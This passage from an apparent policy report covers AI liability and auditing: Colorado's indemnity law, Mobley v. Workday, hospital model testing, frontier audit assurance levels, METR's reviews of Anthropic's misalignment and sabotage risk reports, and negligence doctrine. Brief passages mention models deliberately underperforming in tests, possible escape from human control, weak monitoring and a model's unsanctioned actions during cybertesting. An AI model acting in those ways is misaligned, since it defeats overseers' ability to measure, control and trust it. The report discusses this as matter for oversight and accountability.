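Colorado has restricted such clauses in discrimination cases. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. When a covered AI tool materially influences a decision that breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, the developer and deployer are each assigned their share of the fault. The deployer remains responsible for its own conduct, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to.

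Suppose a Colorado court awarded rejected applicants $1 million and found the hiring tool's developer 70% at fault. The developer would owe $700,000 and the parcel company $300,000. A clause requiring the parcel company to reimburse the developer's $700,000 would be void, though either company could insure against its own share. There is an exception if the developer gave deployers the required documentation but its customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended.

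The required documentation covers several of the precautions that the invented developer missed. From January 2027, a developer must tell each deployer about:

- the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations
- the kinds of data that went into its training
- how to use and monitor it, and how people should review its decisions
- any update likely to affect its results materially, within a reasonable time

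Public release notes are enough for an update only if the developer also tells each deployer directly about them. The parcel company would have to offer rejected applicants a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool and must not accept its answer by default.

The law firm Goodwin expects the limit on indemnities to make developers and deployers more careful. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, but predicts that companies may do much of this work anyway to show that they took reasonable care. Developers will also have a reason to define intended uses precisely. That could give customers clearer instructions, but it could also lead developers to disclaim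 uses they know are common.

Chang is more favourable to indemnities, arguing that companies can negotiate who bears the risk once the law has established who is responsible to the victim. This works best when the customer can judge what it is buying. A large bank might accept the risk only after seeing the developer's test results and getting a lower price. A parcel company that must accept a large vendor's standard terms may see no results, and the developer would then save nothing by paying for a test. Colorado's rule is therefore more useful to small customers, but it covers only discrimination. If the X-ray tool misses a patient's pneumonia, the ordinary law of negligence and contract applies.

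### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on a vendor's responsibility for an AI hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

The case rests on anti-discrimination statutes, not negligence. Mobley's surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let these claims continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination by Workday. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited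 candidates. She accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The program's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule and the program applied it. Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

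Many tools fall between these two examples because they make a recommendation and a recruiter decides. Chang proposes judging whether the vendor is an agent by how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. If recruiters almost never overrule the tool, the vendor is an agent even though a person has the final say. Employers can track how often recruiters disagree with the tool. A very low rate may mean that recruiters have stopped checking, and it is also evidence that the vendor is effectively making the decisions.

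Agents normally act under somebody's control. Chang argues that Workday can be called an agent because employers keep the right to control its software, even though they can't see how it reaches its scores. They can switch features off, change the settings, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. Making the vendor liable doesn't excuse an employer that fails to use those powers.

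In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this was the first of two steps, and defendants typically ask the court to break up such a group after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Workday disclosed that about 1.1 billion applications were involved. Chang says they were processed, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says they were rejected.

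In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also let Mobley's side pursue a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers's publication that it looks only at job qualifications and rigorously tests its products.

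The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14 to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response of November 10, which opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, by then more than 15,000 people. Workday argues that:

- it "made none of the decisions", because each employer chose which features to switch on and how to configure them
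- there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined
- applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it

Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

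Workday's first argument has some merit where an employer chose a bad setting, but an employer can't correct a bias in the scoring model itself. The second and third arguments show why records matter. Most job applications end in rejection. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant therefore can't tell from a rejection whether the software contributed to it. A log of which feature scored which application would help establish that, and testing for age bias would require some record or estimate of age.

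### Can deployers do their share?

Many deployers don't check the systems they buy. Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Health Affairs* that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 79% of those hospitals had models from their electronic records vendor. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to run such tests. These figures come from hospitals' own survey answers, and a "yes" might refer to one test several years earlier. The University of Michigan's findings about Epic's sepsis model show that a hospital can miss problems if it relies on the vendor's figures.

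The work does not always take many staff hours. Lu and colleagues (2022) checked two models that Stanford used, or was considering, to identify patients who might need a conversation about end-of-life care. The checks took 115 hours, though these were spread over eight to ten months. Stanford also had data scientists on staff and doctors who could supply judgements to compare with the models' output, whereas a rural hospital may have no data scientist.

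Smaller companies may also lack usable records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says most mid-sized companies have data retention rules but often can't prove that those rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, but a company with these gaps would struggle to investigate a complaint.

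Even with more staff, a small deployer may have too few cases to detect a rise in errors quickly. A hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year would need almost two years to collect the 3,800 cases needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. Twenty such hospitals could collect them in about five weeks if they pooled their results. They would need to share only counts of errors and cases, not the images. A fault at one hospital with an unusual scanner might not show up in the pooled figure, so each hospital would still need to run a small check of its own.

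Shah and colleagues (2024) proposed in *JAMA* a national network of laboratories that would test health AI for hospitals that cannot test it themselves. A shared laboratory could test a tool once on data from many places and publish the results by patient group. It would be less useful for finding problems that depend on how one hospital uses the tool, such as alerts that go to the wrong department. The large university hospitals best equipped to run these laboratories also develop AI tools, which could give them a conflict of interest.

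Developers can also make local checks much cheaper. In 2024, Epic released free software that helps hospitals test models on their own patients' data. A developer could also supply a standard set of test cases, a report that counts errors by scanner and patient group, and a warning when results fall outside the expected range. Hospitals would still need to check that the software measures the right things, since a developer may prefer tests that its product passes.

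A deployer's lack of staff doesn't lower the standard of care, because the standard is objective. A clinic that can't validate a tool could use it only as a second opinion, ask for results from similar clinics, or decide not to buy it. But a developer that sells to hundreds of small clinics can foresee that many of them won't run their own tests. If a fault that the developer could have found cheaply then injures a patient, the developer will have difficulty arguing that the clinic should have caught it.

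## What can an outside audit establish, and who is able to perform one?

An outside audit can establish whether specific claims about an AI system held for one version at one time, based on the evidence the auditor saw, but not that the system is safe in general. A hospital that can't test a tool itself may have to rely on such an audit, so it needs to know what the developer showed the auditor and whether the auditor was independent enough to report bad results. Few organisations have the skills to audit the most capable models, and the developer usually decides whether to give them access.

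### What auditors examine

An auditor can examine whether a company obeys the law, whether its internal procedures work, or how its AI system behaves. Take the hiring tool that began rejecting older applicants:

- In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what the developer did with a legal rule, such as Colorado's coming requirement to tell each employer about an important update.
- In an audit of internal controls, the auditor might pick 20 past updates and check that somebody ran the required tests on each one and approved its release.
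- In a system audit, the auditor tests the tool itself, for instance by scoring thousands of past applications and comparing pass rates by age.

The developer could announce the update properly and follow its release procedure exactly, but still fail the system audit because the procedure never required anyone to compare pass rates by age. A buyer who sees a certificate should therefore ask what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures, so a certificate under it doesn't show how often a particular tool makes mistakes.

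### One audit, step by step

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool corrects the fault on portable scanners and then hires an auditor. The developer claims that the new version 5 misses at most 5% of pneumonia cases on either type of scanner.

1. Scope: the auditor will examine version 5 on adult patients. The audit leaves out children and the way radiologists use the tool.
2. Criteria: the tool must miss no more than 5% of cases on each type of scanner. Both sides agree in advance that two radiologists, reading independently, will decide which images show pneumonia.
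3. Access: the auditor gets the tool, the developer's test results and its incident file, and confirms with several hospitals that they run the same version.
4. Evidence: the auditor runs the tool on 1,200 images of pneumonia that the developer has never seen, half from each type of scanner.
5. Findings: the tool misses 24 of 600 cases on fixed scanners (4%) and 45 of 600 on portable ones (7.5%).
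6. Opinion: the auditor states how far the findings support the claim.
7. Follow-up: the developer corrects the tool or narrows its claim, and the auditor tests again.

The auditor can reject the claim about portable scanners. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate on them is probably between 5.4% and 9.6%. The result for fixed scanners is less conclusive, because the range runs from 2.4% to 5.6%. If the tool really misses 4% of cases, the auditor would need roughly 1,500 cases to bring the top of the range below 5%:

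1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,475

Accountants have standard terms for such situations. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong, a qualified opinion means it is right apart from stated exceptions, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge. Accountants also distinguish reasonable assurance, in which the auditor states that a claim is right, from limited assurance, in which the auditor says only that nothing suggested it was wrong. For fixed scanners, this auditor could honestly offer only limited assurance.

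Follow-up is easy to neglect once a company has its certificate. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, gave a good example of follow-up in early 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version dated February 11, then a revised version it received on March 3, and explained how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). It also listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

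### Four levels of assurance

The X-ray audit is manageable because it concerns one tool and one number. Auditing the developer of a general-purpose model is much harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for doing so. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

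The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. Because no single audit can check everything, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much confidence to place in the result.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could believe | What the reader still takes on trust |
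|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor sends requests to several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and sees a little internal information | The auditor's own tests fit what the company says about that system | The company's written statements, and its other systems |
| 2: moderate | Months. The auditor sees some of the models' inner workings, test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff | The company ran the tests it described, and its staff follow its procedures in the cases sampled | That nobody set out to deceive the auditor |
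| 3: high | Several years. The auditor can inspect every model fully and look into any area of concern | Subtle errors, and many attempts at concealment, would probably have come to light | That no very skilful deception took place |
| 4: very high | Continuous. The auditor understands all the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Very little |

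In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically feasible. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much an auditor may have to take on trust. METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That confidence is reasonable if the company is honest and careful. At level 2, an auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare the audited model's statistical "signature" with that of the model customers use.

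Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while the company uses a more capable one internally. Staff might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that behaves well in conversation may cause harm once it can run code, and a company with a secure public service may protect its model weights poorly. The security incidents of 2026 fit this argument because they happened in tests that an audit of the public products would probably have missed.

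The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models. Even a level 4 audit of the model behind the hospital's chatbot would not show whether the hospital had set it up to keep each patient's records separate. Some of the proposal's many co-authors would also be paid to do the work it calls for, because they belong to organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They also have more experience of such work than almost anyone else.

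Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can test whether a tool misses 5% of pneumonia cases, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could form their own view of the risk. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, because readers could see how they had reached their conclusions.

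### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a fairly light audit can add. The report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15 and argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, was low. Its contents list sets out eight main claims behind this conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment the company knows about.

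In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

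METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be. Someone who read only that METR agreed would miss this and might assume that the safeguards had passed an outside check.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Since they did no new testing for it, the review on its own falls short of level 1. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

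METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a light review was therefore useful, because it let METR warn readers that the published report gave too favourable a picture of the monitoring, although readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see the examples themselves.

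More testing might not have settled the question, because auditors can run out of sufficiently difficult tests as models become more capable. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder tasks.

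### Access, publication and redaction

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders work more closely with them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

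| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Power of redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto | Anthropic could redact anything, but did not |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
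| AISI, the British government's institute | Models with some safeguards switched off | Publishes its own reports | Agreements between developers and evaluators are usually confidential |

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show the value of a separate right to publish. AISI published its account of the model's unsanctioned actions on August 4, more than 11 weeks before Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared. But a government institute that mainly tests models may learn little about how a company makes decisions or responds to its staff's warnings.

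METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

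In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

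Here the auditor's access corrected a misleading impression. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published its overall conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, but that review drew on much less. Deeper access gives an auditor better evidence but also more secrets to protect, so the public may see a smaller share of the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

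Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has neither power, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Withdrawing METR's access would attract attention, which gives METR some influence. That influence is probably weakest in a crisis, when a company has the most to hide.

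### How many auditors are there?

Nobody can reliably count the qualified auditors for frontier AI because the field has no general system of accreditation, although some states are starting to register or designate auditors. The announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI name only six organisations that are already evaluating at least one of the companies or have agreed to. Four are OpenAI's assessors, including METR, which also works with Anthropic. The other two, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, work with Anthropic.

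METR's assessment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff that wider auditing would need. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks makes 27.5 weeks of one person's time. Suppose each of the 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index had an assessment of that size twice a year in each of the four areas of risk that Brundage and colleagues list:

13 developers × 4 areas × 2 assessments × 27.5 weeks = 2,860 weeks

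At 48 working weeks a year, that comes to about 60 full-time people, which is few compared with the well over a million employed by the four largest accounting networks. The estimate is too low, because METR answered only one question in its eleven weeks and a level 2 audit would have to answer many. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the main difficulty would be finding people with the right skills. Someone who can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test can usually earn far more working for a developer.

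Philanthropists and governments pay for much of the existing capacity for outside audits. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. The British government put £100 million into the task force that became AISI in 2023, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for AISI's American counterpart in 2024.

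Security adds to the cost of auditing, because an auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target and might be easier to break into than the developers. METR reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security after both attacks.

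An auditor that works for several companies can also do things that none of them could do alone. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR (2026) argues that regular company-wide assessments of this kind are more promising than reviewing a single model when it is released. They would also suit a small workforce of auditors, since one assessment can cover several models.

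### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets the financial test better than most commercial auditors would, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

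Gyges argues that METR isn't independent either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

METR's record is some evidence against this criticism. Besides METR's October findings, its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February report. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

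People also move between developers and the groups that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and one of the reviewers of Anthropic's report, used to work at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps an evaluator know what to look for, but an auditor who hopes to work for a client may avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction. In a field this small, a two-year wait could exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

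Arthur Andersen's financial audits of Enron are a warning against relying on auditors' professional pride. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the energy company's accounts for years while Enron hid its debts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. After Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that Andersen's staff had shredded documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

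Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit, and makes senior members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. It also set up a public body to inspect auditors. The client still chooses and pays its auditor, but a committee of its independent directors now does this instead of its managers.

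Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the bank directly whether the money was there. AI auditors should get their evidence at its source, for example by drawing their own sample from the logs instead of accepting one that the developer selected.

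An experiment in India gives the best evidence that changing who pays the auditor can help. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

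AI developers could likewise pay into a pool, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would work less well with so few auditors, because some would lack the skills for a particular audit or have a conflict of interest. Checking an auditor's judgement that a model has no hidden abilities is also harder than measuring a factory's smoke a second time.

### Can people who rely on an audit sue the auditor?

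The threat of a lawsuit might make auditors more careful, but American courts have long limited claims by outsiders who lose money by relying on an audit. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified accounts that showed a rubber importer with a net worth of over $1 million, although the company was insolvent and had invented more than $700,000 in sales. Ultramares, a lender that had no contract with Touche, relied on the accounts and lost money.

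New York's highest court held in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931) that a lender that had relied on an accounting firm's audit of its borrower could not recover from the firm for ordinary negligence, though it could still sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo was unwilling to expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states now allow negligence claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. An investor who read an AI audit online and bought the developer's shares would probably still have no negligence claim against the auditor.

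Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligence, although she had bought nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a patient whose pneumonia went untreated might have a claim against an auditor who carelessly certified the X-ray tool. The patient would need to show that the certificate made a difference, for example that the hospital would not have bought the tool without it.

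Full liability could ruin an auditor of frontier models. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could never pay for a catastrophe, so it might stay out of the field or write reports too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while taking care that victims still have a remedy. Another compromise is found in German law, which caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million but removes the cap for gross negligence.

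### What better audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that Congress set up after Enron. That board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. An AI version could be far smaller, but it would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors.

An oversight body would also need standards to hold auditors to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very difficult to design tests that measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise. If an oversight body set detailed standards before researchers had solved these problems, auditors might end up checking whatever was easiest to measure. The Center's companion piece,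 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, describes eight factors that effective assessment will require.

Cotra recommends publishing more evidence, which would let outsiders check the auditors and needs no new institution. The main drawback is that rivals and attackers can read the evidence too. A developer could reduce this problem by letting a second auditor see everything the first one saw, though that would occupy more of the few available auditors.

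Narrow tools don't need such elaborate arrangements. If auditing the X-ray tool cost $150,000, the 500 hospitals that use it could pay $300 each and choose the auditor themselves. They could make the developer's cooperation a condition of buying the tool. The auditor would have no reason to please the developer. But if the results became public, hospitals that paid nothing would benefit too. A purchasing group could avoid this problem by paying for the audit from the fees it already collects from its member hospitals.

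## How do courts decide whether the care taken was enough?

A court compares what a company did with what a reasonable company in its position would have done at the time. The evidence includes what others in the industry do, what safety laws and voluntary standards call for, what the company promised, and what expert witnesses consider sensible. Breaking a safety law can be enough to prove carelessness. Jurors weigh the other evidence and can reject any of it.

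Few AI cases have reached a ruling on whether enough care was taken. The clearest ruling on a developer's care came from a Georgia court in 2025, and the developer won. The best-known lawsuits, over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, have either been settled or are still undecided.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the captains' own sets didn't work. Both tugs therefore missed a forecast of bad weather, and the captain of the *Montrose* admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. But most other tug companies didn't supply radios either.

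In 1932, Judge Learned Hand, who later devised the Hand formula, held that a tug owner's failure to provide radio receivers was not excused by the fact that most other owners didn't provide them either. A reliable receiver cost little. Hand accepted that common practice is usually sensible, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

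Industry custom therefore helps the injured person more than the defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following those practices is weaker evidence that a company took enough care. If every AI developer ran security tests without checking whether the model could reach the internet, a court could still find them all negligent, because the check costs almost nothing.

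Medicine is the main exception. In most malpractice cases, a doctor who followed accepted practice has met the standard of care. Ramakrishnan cites proposals by Sharma and by Choi to hold AI developers to a similar professional standard. But doctors have licences, common training and long-settled procedures. AI developers don't yet agree on what red-teaming means, so a court that treated custom as decisive would often find none to apply.

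### How a leading practice becomes the expected one

Hand found that only one tug company routinely supplied radios. Its practice still mattered because it showed that radios worked at sea and that an owner could afford them.

The same could happen with AI. After its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic began asking its partners to verify that each test was sealed off from the internet. Even if only one developer does this, an outsider injured by another developer's test can use it to show that the precaution is feasible. Once several do it, an expert can testify that competent developers take this precaution. Once a standards body recommends it, a developer can no longer claim it didn't know about the precaution and will have to explain why its tests were different.

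Not every precaution will spread this way. Few organisations can audit a frontier model, so a court could hardly expect every small developer to have on-site auditors. Other developers can't copy a method that its inventor keeps secret. A practice may also be common but ineffective, and a court needs some evidence that the practice would have prevented the injury.

Courts judge a precaution by what people knew when the defendant acted. If a test in May 2026 harmed an outside company, the jury should ask what a reasonable developer knew in May, even if the trial takes place in 2029 and by then every developer seals its tests.

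### Statutes, voluntary standards and promises

When a company breaks a safety statute, the court may treat the breach itself as negligence (negligence per se). Van der Merwe and colleagues describe such a breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm.

The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows how much this condition matters. A shipowner broke a law requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed a customer's sheep into the sea. The customer lost because Parliament had required the pens to prevent disease, not drowning. If a chatbot user died by suicide, a law requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line would fit the family's claim much better than a law setting a deadline for reporting incidents to a state agency. The family would also find it difficult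 to show that a late report had caused the death.

Some families are already arguing negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the eight lawsuits described in the lawyers' motion rely on it.

Voluntary standards carry less weight than statutes, but a jury can consider them. NIST's framework calls for a monitoring plan without setting sample sizes or error limits. The framework would therefore be strong evidence against a developer that had no plan, but would not help much in deciding whether a particular plan was good enough.

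A company's internal rules are also evidence, though courts are wary of treating them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the verdict because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. If manuals set the legal standard, companies would have a reason to make them less demanding. An AI developer that misses its own target of 10,000 test cases may still have taken reasonable care.

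A promise to the public is more serious, because people may rely on it. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a lawsuit over the death of Joshua Enneking in August 2025. His mother alleges that ChatGPT told him it would escalate imminent suicide plans so that police could intervene, but that no system of human review existed. If she proves this, she can argue that a false assurance of help was more dangerous than no assurance.

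Plaintiffs may also use companies' own statements about the dangers of AI against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which it filed in November with three other groups, quotes many such statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX or their executives. In one, a stock-market filing, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups want a court order under California's unfair competition law, not damages for negligence.

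In a negligence case, such warnings would help show that serious harm was foreseeable, but they would be weaker evidence about a particular fault. For example, a chief executive's remark that AI could end civilisation doesn't show that the company should have known its X-ray tool was missing pneumonia in images from portable scanners.

### Expert witnesses and the *Walters* ruling

An injured person usually needs an expert to explain which precaution was missing and why a competent developer would have taken it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Walters had no such expert, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

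Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the claim failed for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show the necessary harm.

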